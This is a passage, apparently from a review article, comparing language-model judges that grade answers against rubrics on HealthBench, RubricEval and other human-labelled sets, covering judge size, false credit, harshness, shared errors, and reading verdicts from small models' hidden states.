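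At least for a judge of GPT-4o-mini's capacity, most of the rubric's benefit doesn't seem to come from new knowledge. The judge may do better because the criteria are set before it reads an answer, so a polished answer can't shape them. The same rubric also applies to all 16 answers the policy writes for a prompt, which should make the differences between their scores more reliable.

Part of the 8-point gain may come from how HealthBench is scored. It awards points for many separate items, so a policy trained on any list of items, even a mediocre one, may learn to include more in its answers and score higher. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that testing on the same benchmark magnifies the gains. But their results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, indicate that the scoring doesn't explain all of the improvement. The best rubric method beat direct scoring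 there by up to 7% in relative terms, and a multiple-choice test gives no points for including more in an answer.

Gunjal and colleagues favour relief from weighing as the explanation for why rubrics help small judges, since a rubric breaks the evaluation into yes-or-no criteria. But the judges in the four-judge comparison never gave yes-or-no verdicts. They used implicit aggregation, with instructions to consider all the criteria "holistically" and return a single rating. They had as much to weigh as before, and possibly more, so relief from weighing was not what helped the 7B judge.

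The experiments with GPT-4o-mini don't favour that explanation either. Explicit aggregation, which uses separate verdicts, did slightly worse overall. The generic rubric also used separate verdicts, on four broad criteria, and did worse than the rubrics written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the requirements and common mistakes that generic criteria leave out. Another reason may be that four equally weighted verdicts allow only five different rewards, so many of the 16 answers to a prompt must tie.

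A 7B judge might still need to score one criterion at a time, even if GPT-4o-mini doesn't. The judge-size comparison can't settle this because it covered only direct scoring and implicit aggregation. It also used only one kind of rubric. The evidence that direction matters more than knowledge comes entirely from GPT-4o-mini, and knowledge might well matter more for a 7B judge.

### Qwen judges on three levels of detail

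*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026), a later study that also used HealthBench, compared several Qwen judges of different sizes in four conditions. In one, the judge gave a single score without a rubric. In the other three, the judge checked one criterion at a time and a formula added up the points. The coarsest rubric had five fixed criteria: accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following. The next had 37 criteria that many questions share, and the most specific had the criteria that physicians wrote for the individual question.

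The good answers again came from physicians. To make the bad ones, Dhole gave Qwen3-30B-A3B a HealthBench question with criteria from other, randomly chosen questions, and had it write an answer that followed those criteria. The resulting answers address the question but focus on the wrong things.

The judges chose the physician's answer most often when they had the question-specific criteria. The 37 shared criteria also beat having no rubric, but Dhole does not claim that the five broad criteria did. The judges often marked both answers as meeting the coarse criteria, so many pairs tied.

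One question in the set comes from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. Suppose the bad answer is clear and factually correct but mostly about recovery after the birth. It could pass on accuracy and communication quality, as the physician's answer would. One of the physicians' criteria is that the answer should tell her to raise her hips and not push the umbilical cord back in if it slips out first. A judge that checks for this can tell the two answers apart without knowing what a prolapsed cord is.

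This design isolates specificity better than the Scale AI comparison does. With all three rubrics, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, so not having to weigh the criteria against each other can't explain why the most specific rubric did best. The number of criteria does differ, though, and five verdicts produce ties more easily than a longer list. The comparison with no rubric is harder to interpret because the judge both gets criteria and switches from a single score to separate verdicts.

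The test also avoids the circularity of the spoiled copies. On 300 questions, a 4B Qwen judge gave the physicians' answers an average of only 36.6% on the physicians' criteria, so the criteria are far from describing the good answers. But the bad answers still give specific rubrics an advantage, because Dhole built them to miss what the question needs. The good and bad answers also have different authors, so a judge that prefers the style of a language model would choose wrongly without a rubric. Some of the improvement may come from overcoming that preference.

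The study only partly supports the original claim. It confirms that specific criteria help Qwen judges of various sizes, but Dhole does not report that smaller judges gain more.

### When the rubric itself is poor

The rest of Dhole's study is about who can write such criteria. Qwen3-14B wrote sensible but generic rubrics when it was shown no examples. For the woman in labour, its criteria covered urgent transfer, warning signs and how to arrange transport, but left out most of what the physicians wanted her to know while she waited. In terms of the three explanations, such a rubric provides direction but little knowledge.

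It also contained a more basic mistake in five of the model's ten criteria. The scoring formula adds the points of every criterion that an answer meets, so a negative criterion has to describe a fault, but these five describe things a good answer should do. One subtracts 4 points if the answer "does not downplay the urgency of complications". The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the reversed ones to −17, so an answer that met all ten would score zero if the judge applied them literally. This may be why the physicians' answers averaged −3.5% under rubrics written this way, compared with 36.6% under the physicians' own rubrics.

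Giving the rubric writer examples helped considerably. RubricRAG, the study's method, finds similar questions and adds their physician-written rubrics to the prompt, using 20 of them on HealthBench. The average score of the physicians' answers rose to 40.8%, close to the 36.6% from the physicians' rubrics. The rank correlation with scores from those rubrics rose from 0.426 to 0.545. The new rubrics were more specific and helped the judge choose the good answer more often, but they were also more repetitive. For the labour question, one criterion rewards the advice to transfer to a better-equipped hospital and another penalises its absence, so the same point counts twice.

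Physicians' rubrics also have problems. For the same question, they award 7 points for saying that walking and "light pressure" may help when labour is slow, and deduct 10 for recommending "light abdominal pressure" to stimulate contractions. One sentence could easily earn an answer the 7 points and lose it the 10. A judge needs medical knowledge and careful reading to apply these criteria as the physicians intended, and greater specificity has made its task harder.

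Dhole's results might seem to conflict with the earlier finding that rubrics from a 7B model work almost as well as those from much larger ones. When Dhole used Qwen3 models of 8B and below to write rubrics, they often failed even to produce a list in the required format. The scoring method may explain some of the difference. In the Scale AI experiment, GPT-4o-mini read each rubric as a whole and gave one rating, so it could disregard a criterion with the wrong sign or treat two criteria that made the same point as one. A formula that adds up separate verdicts can do neither, so a developer who splits up the grading to help a small judge will also need a better rubric.

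## Explicit criteria tested across weak and strong judges

When every judge receives the same clear criterion, they all know what to look for, so a stronger judge can only be better at checking whether an answer meets it. The size of this advantage depends on the kind of criterion and on whether models or people supplied the correct verdicts.

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a model's answer and one criterion. The judge decides whether the answer meets the criterion. The criteria come from six existing benchmarks of instruction following, and people wrote or checked all of them. One criterion is that a list runs from the oldest publishing date to the newest, and another is that the model answers in the persona of a painfully shy 11-year-old girl. The answers are the ordinary output of nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters,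 so the failures arose naturally, unlike those in the spoiled copies used in the HealthBench tests.

### How the cases got their labels

Labelling thousands of cases by hand was too slow, so models did most of the labelling. Four judges from different developers (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) first graded each answer against its whole checklist. If all four agreed on a criterion, the team discarded that case. Otherwise, the same judges graded the criterion again, on its own and with a written rationale. The 2,034 cases on which they now agreed form the easy set, with their shared verdict as the label. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four rationales and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 cases on which these two agreed form the hard set, and the team dropped the others.

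Pan and colleagues checked this procedure on 506 human-labelled cases. When the four judges were unanimous, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, and the arbitration step raised this to 85.4%. In a random sample of 160 finished cases, people agreed with 85.0% of the labels.

The selection of cases affects the scores. Every "easy" case had divided four strong judges when they graded the whole checklist, so a judge is probably more accurate on everyday criteria than it is here. At least one of the four had been wrong on every hard case, so their average accuracy on the hard set in that round was at most 75%. This partly explains the low hard-set scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, much as the LLMBar filter put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. But the hard set favors o3, because each hard label is a verdict that o3 gave.

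### Size, generation and reasoning

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones. A judge that always answers "met" scores 50%. All the judges had to give a rationale before the verdict.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set | Part in the labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | – | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 | – | none |
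| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.6 | – | none |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 | – | none |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | – | none |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9 | – | none |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 | none |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 | none |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6 | 75.9 | none |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 | first rounds |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | 59.2 | first rounds (experimental version) |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1 | first rounds |
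| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.6 | arbiter |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 79.9 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 | none |
| o3 | – | 84.8 | arbiter |

The two weakest judges are not far above chance, on criteria that four stronger models applied unanimously once they looked at them one at a time. An explicit criterion clearly doesn't make a weak judge equal to a strong one. (The scores cover only the verdicts that the judges wrote, which may understate what a small model's hidden states encode.)

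Within a family, the larger model scores higher. The 70B Llama scores 19 points more than the 8B one, and the 32B Qwen2.5 scores 11 points more than the 7B one. But Qwen3-8B scores nearly 17 points more than Qwen2.5-7B, which is almost the same size, and this puts it ahead of Qwen2.5-32B and close to the 70B Llama. Qwen3-8B is from a newer generation and was also trained to reason at length. Comparing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B gives a rough idea of what reasoning adds, because they have the same size and developer but QwQ-32B was trained to reason at length. QwQ-32B leads by 3.8 points overall, and its lead ranges from about 1 point on instructions in a system prompt to 9.5 points on instructions with several simultaneous constraints.

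Reasoning seems to matter more on the hard set. GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, and the version of Qwen3-235B without long reasoning are practically equal on easy cases, but GPT-OSS-120B leads by 12 points on hard ones despite being smaller. The labels are o3's verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini come from the same developer as o3, so they may share some of its tendencies as well as its skill. The Gemini 3 models, which scored about 80% and 83%, are better evidence because Google's models had no part in the arbitration.

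It is unclear how much higher a judge could score, because some of the labels may be wrong. When o3 judged the hard cases without the other models' rationales, its verdicts differed from its earlier ones about 15% of the time. The test on human-labelled disputes suggests that roughly the same share of the labels is wrong, in which case even a perfect judge would score only about 85%.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole checklist

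Pan and colleagues then varied the grading method for two judges on a subset of the cases. The judge received either one criterion or the whole checklist, and either gave its verdict directly or wrote a rationale first.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B, all | Easy | Hard | GPT-4.1, all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, verdict only | 61.0 | 66.0 | 49.0 | 63.4 | 69.1 | 50.5 |
| Checklist, rationale first | 69.9 | 77.2 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
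| One criterion, verdict only | 69.0 | 79.7 | 51.0 | 75.5 | 86.5 | 56.0 |
| One criterion, rationale first | 77.4 | 88.0 | 62.8 | 82.2 | 95.7 | 63.2 |

Both judges improve when they write a rationale and when they see one criterion at a time. Qwen2.5-32B, the weaker judge, gains slightly more than GPT-4.1 from writing a rationale (8 to 9 points, against about 7) but less from seeing one criterion at a time (about 8 points, against 12). With both changes together, Qwen2.5-32B gains 16 points and GPT-4.1 gains 19, so the weaker judge doesn't gain more overall. However, two judges are weak evidence for a general rule.

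The labelling procedure also favours the last row. A case entered the easy set only if the four labelling judges disagreed when grading checklists and then agreed when grading one criterion with a rationale. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so its 95.7% largely reflects it repeating its earlier verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B was not, but it was still tested on cases selected because other models had disagreed on them when grading checklists. On the hard set, where the labelling judges also disagreed in the single-criterion round, splitting the checklist adds only 2 to 5.5 points.

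Strong judges agree on most criteria in an ordinary rubric whether the criteria are scored together or separately, and Pan and colleagues excluded those criteria. This probably explains why isolating each medical criterion made so little difference for Mahmoud and colleagues. Splitting a rubric should help mainly on the contested criteria, and it means paying for one request per criterion.

The grading method also affects how much judges' scores differ. Three judges graded the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B on CFBench, one of the source benchmarks. With a checklist and no rationale, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80% under GPT-4o and 55% under GPT-5.1. With single criteria and a rationale, the three judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

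### Exact criteria separate the judges most

Pan and colleagues sorted the criteria into 13 types and reported four judges' accuracy on each. Below is a selection, in percent.

| Type of criterion | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | o3-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of items | 61.3 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 94.7 | 33.4 |
| Number of items | 68.7 | 78.6 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 19.9 |
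| Format | 66.8 | 75.9 | 84.9 | 86.1 | 19.3 |
| Must leave something out | 71.4 | 80.4 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 16.4 |
| Must include something | 72.3 | 77.1 | 80.6 | 86.8 | 14.5 |
| Quality of the writing or content | 72.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 83.2 | 10.7 |
| Staying on topic | 72.9 | 72.9 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 10.6 |
| Keeping to a persona | 72.0 | 71.1 | 77.6 | 81.6 | 10.5 |
| Style and tone | 79.0 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 87.0 | 8.0 |

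Pan and colleagues identify persona, topic, format and quality as common weak spots, and suggest using code to check format where possible. The last column shows that the judges differ most on completely specific criteria, a pattern they don't discuss. Checking whether a list runs from oldest to newest requires no interpretation, yet GPT-4o gets 39% of these verdicts wrong, compared with 5% for GPT-OSS-120B, so GPT-4o is misapplying a criterion that already gives it enough detail. On a vague criterion, such as whether each sentence is clear, a stronger judge is only about 10 points better.

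This conflicts with the idea that specific criteria narrow the gap between weak and strong judges. A specific criterion removes the need for knowledge, for example by naming the dose, but it may still require a laborious check that a weak judge does badly. The comparison needs some caution because the labels for vague criteria are probably noisier, which lowers the scores of good judges. Some types are also rare, so the 33-point gap for ordering could be based on few cases.

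Requirements to leave something out were no harder for these judges than requirements to include something. In two cases, the judges were at least 3 points more accurate on requirements to leave something out, and in the other two the difference was about a point or less.

### Physicians as the standard

Accuracy alone doesn't show which way a judge errs, and labels from other models can't show an error that all models share, so researchers need human labels to identify both.

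OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, includes a test of this kind, with 60,896 physician verdicts on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1 was the best grader in OpenAI's own comparison. OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for the model, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reran GPT-4.1 on 3,000 of the answers and got 0.707. Macro-F1 averages a judge's F1 scores on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when it should.

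In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) compared physicians with each other on 52 of the conversations and got a score of 0.728. A score near 0.71 is therefore better than it looks, since even a very capable judge can hardly do much better than 0.728 against individual physicians.

The effect of changing the judge is clearer in *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), which tested graders for an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Five judges used HealthBench's grading prompt on 6,853 physician-labelled combinations of prompt, answer and criterion. In the table, the false-credit column is the share of unmet criteria that the judge marked as met. The last column is the share of met criteria that the judge credited, minus the false-credit share. This difference is the incentive from the bicarbonate example, the extra credit an answer gets for meeting a criterion.

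| Judge | Agreement with physicians' consensus | Credit for met criteria | False credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7 | 96.3 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4 | 92.9 | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6 | 84.0 | 32.1 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1 | 80.7 | 30.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 18.1 | 52.0 |

Llama 4 Maverick agrees with physicians more than any other judge does, at 88.7%, but it is the worst at separating met criteria from unmet ones. Its agreement is high because the physicians marked most criteria as met and it nearly always does the same. It gives credit for more than half of the criteria that an answer fails.

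GPT-5 gives the least false credit, but it also denies credit for 30% of the criteria that physicians marked as met. Its difference is almost the same as that of GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5 is mostly a stricter judge than GPT-5-mini and barely better at telling good answers from bad. Ren chose GPT-OSS-120B because it is open and its overall rate of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians'. That is sensible for reporting a score, but only differences between answers count in training, and there these averages give little reason to prefer one of the three. But the averages don't show whether a judge's false credit mostly goes to a kind of answer that a policy could learn to write.

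Other medical tests also find large differences in strictness. *MedPsy* (2026) had three judges grade the same models on HealthBench's criteria. Scores were always highest with CompassJudger-2-32B, lower with Llama-3.3-70B and lowest with GPT-OSS-120B, although the models stayed in nearly the same order. GPT-OSS-120B was only middling in strictness among Ren's five judges, so a judge's strictness should be reported relative to specific other judges.

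### When newer judges reason more

The most recent medical comparison uses stronger judges and more careful labels. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. Physicians reviewed every criterion and fixed those that were contradictory or unfinished. Two physicians then graded an existing model answer for each conversation, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The team tested nine grader settings against the resulting 997 labelled verdicts, using the same kind of F1 measure.

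| Judge | Balanced F1 | Average error in an answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no thinking | 0.851 | −0.046 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default thinking | 0.847 | −0.130 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low thinking | 0.846 | −0.141 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium thinking | 0.825 | −0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no thinking | 0.824 | −0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low thinking | 0.820 | −0.109 |
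| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low thinking | 0.820 | −0.192 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −0.219 |

A 27-billion-parameter open model matched Anthropic's far more expensive Opus. Both agreed with the settled labels about as well as one of the two physicians did (0.858), while the physicians agreed with each other at only 0.756. For well-repaired medical criteria, a current judge of moderate size may therefore be close to the limit set by human disagreement.

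Qwen3.8-27B lost about 3 points when it was allowed to reason, and the confidence intervals for both losses exclude zero. Pan and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps partly because reasoning models helped make the labels in RubricEval, while physicians made the HealthBench labels. A judge that reasons may apply the wording more literally than a physician would, and HealthBench's grading prompt encourages this by requiring every part of a compound criterion to hold. This result comes from only one judge, though, and reasoning clearly helps with checks that take work, such as checking the order of a list.

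The judges gave lower scores than the physicians did in all nine settings. Withholding credit for good content and noticing more faults both lower an answer's total, so the scores can't be used to tell which the judges did.

### Classifiers and language models on nine sets of human labels

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) makes the widest comparison with human labels. It tests whether decision models, a much cheaper kind of judge, could replace language models. A decision model is a classifier that takes a question and a fixed set of permitted answers and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The study covers two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which is a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B.

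Their competitors were three low-priced language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and, in a later run, a higher-priced model from each developer. Every judge received the same criteria for 5,003 text-criterion pairs, divided into nine panels. Two panels, RiceChem and one from HealthBench, use criteria that are either met or unmet. Teaching assistants graded the students' chemistry answers in RiceChem, and physicians graded the HealthBench panel. The other seven panels mostly use scales with three to five levels and cover essays by learners of English, chatbot replies, whole dialogues and long answers to everyday questions.

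Judging all nine panels cost six cents with Jev and between 29 and 325 times as much with the language models. Accuracy differed much less than cost. In 27 comparisons, one for each language model on each panel, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. The results on the two panels with yes-or-no criteria, in percent, were as follows.

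| Judge | RiceChem accuracy | False credit | Credit wrongly denied | HealthBench accuracy | False credit | Credit wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0 | 32.2 | 10.1 | 77.1 | 31.4 | 15.6 |
| Decider | 80.3 | 28.6 | 13.6 | 75.4 | 38.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8 | 30.1 | 16.8 | 70.4 | 17.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 79.6 | 22.3 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2 | 30.4 | 14.2 | 76.4 | 23.9 | 23.4 |

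RiceChem's criteria are specific to each question and are mostly about whether the student stated a particular fact. Most of the judges still gave credit for about 30% of the criteria that students had not met. Luna was lenient on chemistry and very strict on health, so leniency depends on the material and the criteria as well as on the judge.

Rao and Callison-Burch first gave Jev the bare RiceChem criteria, and it gave false credit for 61.1% of the unmet ones. They then added a fixed instruction to determine whether the submission satisfies the criterion, and defined "met" as the thing described being present in the submission. False credit fell to 34.9%, and Jev denied no more credit than before. The criterion that improved most states only that any additional energy becomes kinetic energy, without saying to check whether the student wrote this. The statement is true either way, so Jev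 may have been judging the physics instead of the answer.

On HealthBench, the same instruction raised Jev's accuracy by only 1 point and lowered the Decider's by 7.6. Jev's largest loss, about 31 points, was on a criterion that requires an answer to contain no dangerous inaccuracies. The instruction defines "met" as present, which fits badly here because the criterion is met when such inaccuracies are absent. At most 13 pairs involved this criterion, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

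### Harsher than the human raters

On six of the seven panels with scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than people did. The gap was largest on the essays. In the human raters' labels, 36.3% of the ratings were at the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the language models. Luna matched the human label exactly on 14.1% of the essay criteria and Gemini on 29.8%, while a human rater matched it on 51.4%.

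These results complicate the usual view that judges are too lenient. Part of the explanation may be that the judges saw only the written scale, while human raters often follow conventions it leaves out, such as how good a learner's essay has to be for a 4. Rao and Callison-Burch propose this explanation, but they inferred it from the errors afterwards and haven't tested it with example essays.

The study's wording may also have made the essay scale stricter. It describes the top level for each trait as "native-like facility", a phrase the original scale uses only for the highest overall grade. A judge that takes this literally will rarely give a 5. The study also rounded up nearly half of the essay labels, which were averages halfway between two levels, but the language models rated the essays lower than the unrounded averages too.

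The Decider used the same scale and came close to the human raters, with up to 51.0% exact matches, so wording can't be the whole explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for this. The Decider's result does show that a judge can apply these criteria roughly as people do without seeing any examples.

The same judge can give false credit and still rate harshly. It may credit a chemistry answer for a fact the answer only hints at, and also rate an excellent essay as merely good. False credit is the main risk for training, since a judge that marks every essay one level down still ranks them in the same order. Harshness becomes a problem when the judge never uses the top levels, because the policy then gets no extra reward for improving from good to excellent.

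### The same wrong answers

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges err independently, which would let a developer catch one judge's mistakes by asking another. They took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident on each of the seven panels with scales, 84 in all, and checked what the three language models had answered. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

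Some of this overlap would occur anyway, because judges that all rate too low will often pick the same level. The expected overlap was estimated from how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. By this estimate, independent errors would have produced an overlap of 50.3%. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

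The human labels account for part of the excess. On the panels with several raters per text, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on texts where the raters disagreed. In some of these cases, the judges' answer may be defensible and the label may be the outlier. Rater disagreement can't explain the shared errors on texts where the raters were unanimous, but there were only ten of these.

More computation made little difference. Gemini wrote 2.8 times as much with high reasoning effort as at its default setting, yet no language model's accuracy over all nine panels changed by more than half a point. Grading whole rubrics instead of single criteria also left the main findings unchanged. The more expensive models repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and still graded more harshly than people on the same six panels. Jev was significantly better than these models twice and significantly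 worse four times, so it lost only two of its leads when compared with them.

This is a fairly weak test of capacity because the higher-priced Google and DeepSeek models are older than the cheaper ones they replaced, and the study includes no flagship model. But Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work on more than 350 models, which found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across developers. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer mistakes than a weak one but still share many of those that remain.

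Shared errors limit what a developer can gain by combining judges. In a cascade, a cheap judge answers everything and passes its uncertain verdicts to a better one. The decision models' confidence was a usable guide to their errors on most panels, so cascades often cut the cost by more than half. But with the low-priced language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge's accuracy by more than 2.7 points, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. With the higher-priced models, the gain was at most 1.7 points over the best judge of either price.

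A panel that decides by vote has the same weakness. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, the middle verdict of the three language models matched the human label once. Using judges from several model families, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for their reference panel, protects against errors specific to one family, but not against errors they all share. Pan and colleagues take a similar risk by treating agreement among models as the correct label. Finding such errors requires comparing at least a sample of the verdicts with human ones.

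## Reading a small judge's verdict from its hidden states

Almost every judge discussed so far gave its verdict in writing. When a small model writes that an unmet criterion is met, it may be unable to distinguish met from unmet criteria, or its hidden states may contain the distinction even though its written verdict is wrong. In the second case, a developer could keep the cheap model and read the verdict from its hidden states.

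Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that small models' hidden states often hold more information about an answer's quality than their written verdicts do, because judging an answer takes less capacity than producing one. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of models as small as 0.6 billion parameters to predict the scores of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger judge. On most of their maths and science tasks, the classifiers' F1 was over 20 points higher than that of the same models' written scores. But the criteria were broad, such as logicality and fluency. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to question-specific criteria and then trained policies with the resulting judges.

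### Three readings of the same model

Xie and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a question, an answer and one criterion, and obtained its verdict in three ways.

For a generated verdict, the model writes 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, in a fixed format with no explanation. Any other output is invalid.

For a log-probability verdict, the prompt asks for "Yes" or "No", but the model doesn't write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it writes one, so the team could compare the two probabilities directly. With q for the question, y for the answer and c for the criterion, the margin is

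Δ = log P(Yes | q, y, c) − log P(No | q, y, c)

A margin above zero counts as "met". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.3, the margin is log 2, or about 0.69. The logistic function turns this margin into a score between 0 and 1, here 0.67, which equals the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two probabilities.

The third method is a probe. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the criterion is met. The team trained the probe on GPT-4o's verdicts, which didn't change the language model. For the main science test, they used about 18,000 verdicts, which cost about $12. They used part of the labelled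 data to choose which layer to read and how high the probability must be to count as "met".

### Two sets of graded answers

PointRubric covers general questions from the OpenRubrics collection. GPT-4o rewrote each rubric as two "hard" criteria for explicit requirements, each with a weight of 3, and four "soft" criteria for quality, each with a weight of 1. Each of the 1,042 questions has four answers. One satisfies the whole rubric, one sounds authoritative but is irrelevant, one was meant to satisfy about half the criteria, and one was written by a model that hadn't seen the rubric. The team kept a question only if GPT-4o gave the first answer 10 out of 10 and the second at most 3, so many of the verdicts should be easy. The prompt for the half-compliant answers also includes an instruction to list the rules obeyed and disobeyed, which would give the verdicts away if the team left that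 list in the answers.

RaR-Science-Static is closer to what a judge is given in training. It contains 1,500 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each, from RaR-Science, the science counterpart of the medical dataset that Gunjal and colleagues released. Each question has the dataset's reference answer and one from Qwen3-4B. One question gives a gas molecule's most probable velocity and the average distance it travels between collisions, and asks for the average time between collisions. The sample answer divides the distance by the velocity. It meets the criterion about the formula but not the one that requires converting the most probable velocity to the average velocity first.

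GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts for both sets. The table shows weighted accuracy for PointRubric and macro-F1 for science, both on questions held out from training.

| Judge | PointRubric, generated | Log-probability | Probe | Science, generated | Log-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
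| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

On science criteria, the 1.7B model scores 0.443 with generated verdicts, 0.449 with log-probabilities and 0.835 with a probe. The probe score is far better than that of the 8B model's generated verdicts and almost as good as that of the 8B model's probe. Model size affects probe scores much less than it affects the scores of generated verdicts.

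The 4B model provides cleaner evidence that a judge's written verdict can fail to reflect information in the model. Its science score rises from 0.496 to 0.738 when the team compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of having it write a digit. This improvement required no training on GPT-4o's verdicts, so the information must already have been in the model. The two prompts are also worded differently, though, which may account for some of the gain.

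The generated verdicts were also at a disadvantage because the prompt didn't allow an explanation. In earlier experiments, judges of similar size did better when they could write a rationale or reason at length, but Xie and colleagues didn't include a judge that does either.

### Mostly false credit, with few invalid verdicts

Formatting failures can make a judge look far worse than it is. Xie and colleagues also tested Rubric-RM-8B, a model trained to use a rubric to choose the better of two answers, and could parse its choice in only about 40% of cases.

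The 1.7B model's main problem on science was false credit, not unreadable verdicts. Its generated verdicts were wrong on 40.9% of the 4,518 held-out decisions. It wrongly gave credit on 33.7% of decisions and wrongly denied it on 4.2%. The remaining errors, about 3% of decisions, were presumably unreadable verdicts. Even if all of those had been right, the model would still have been wrong about 38% of the time. On a larger set with more answers to the same questions, 5% of its verdicts were unreadable.

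Xie and colleagues don't report a rate of invalid verdicts for PointRubric, where it could matter more. A judge that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.64 there, and one that marked every criterion as unmet would score about 0.36. The 1.7B model scored 0.518, which is worse than marking everything as met. The 0.6B model scored 0.370, barely better than marking everything as unmet. The 0.6B model may have marked nearly every criterion as unmet, or many of its verdicts may have been invalid.

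The science figures also show that the 1.7B model's generated verdicts would be of little use in training. The error shares and macro-F1 scores imply that about 38% of the criteria were unmet. The model credited roughly nine in ten criteria whether they were met or unmet, so an answer gained almost nothing by meeting one. The probe credited about 85% of the met criteria and 18% of the unmet ones, a difference of nearly 70 points.

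One question asks for the main process that releases energy in stars, and a criterion requires the answer to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The one-line answer, "Conversion of hydrogen into helium via nuclear fusion", names the process but doesn't give this explanation. The generated verdict gives it credit anyway, while GPT-4o and the probe don't. The probe can also be too strict. In another case, it denied credit for the form of a wavefunction even though the answer stated it explicitly.

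### What else could produce a high probe score

The jump from 0.449 to 0.835 probably overstates how much information about the correct verdict is in the 1.7B model's hidden states but missing from its output. The log-probability judge used a fixed cut-off of zero for its margin, while the team chose the probe's cut-off with labelled data. A model biased towards "Yes" could have a positive margin on nearly every criterion, but a larger one when the criterion is met. Raising the cut-off would then fix many of its errors without a probe. Xie and colleagues don't report a log-probability score with an adjusted cut-off, so it is unclear how much of the difference the choice of cut-off explains.

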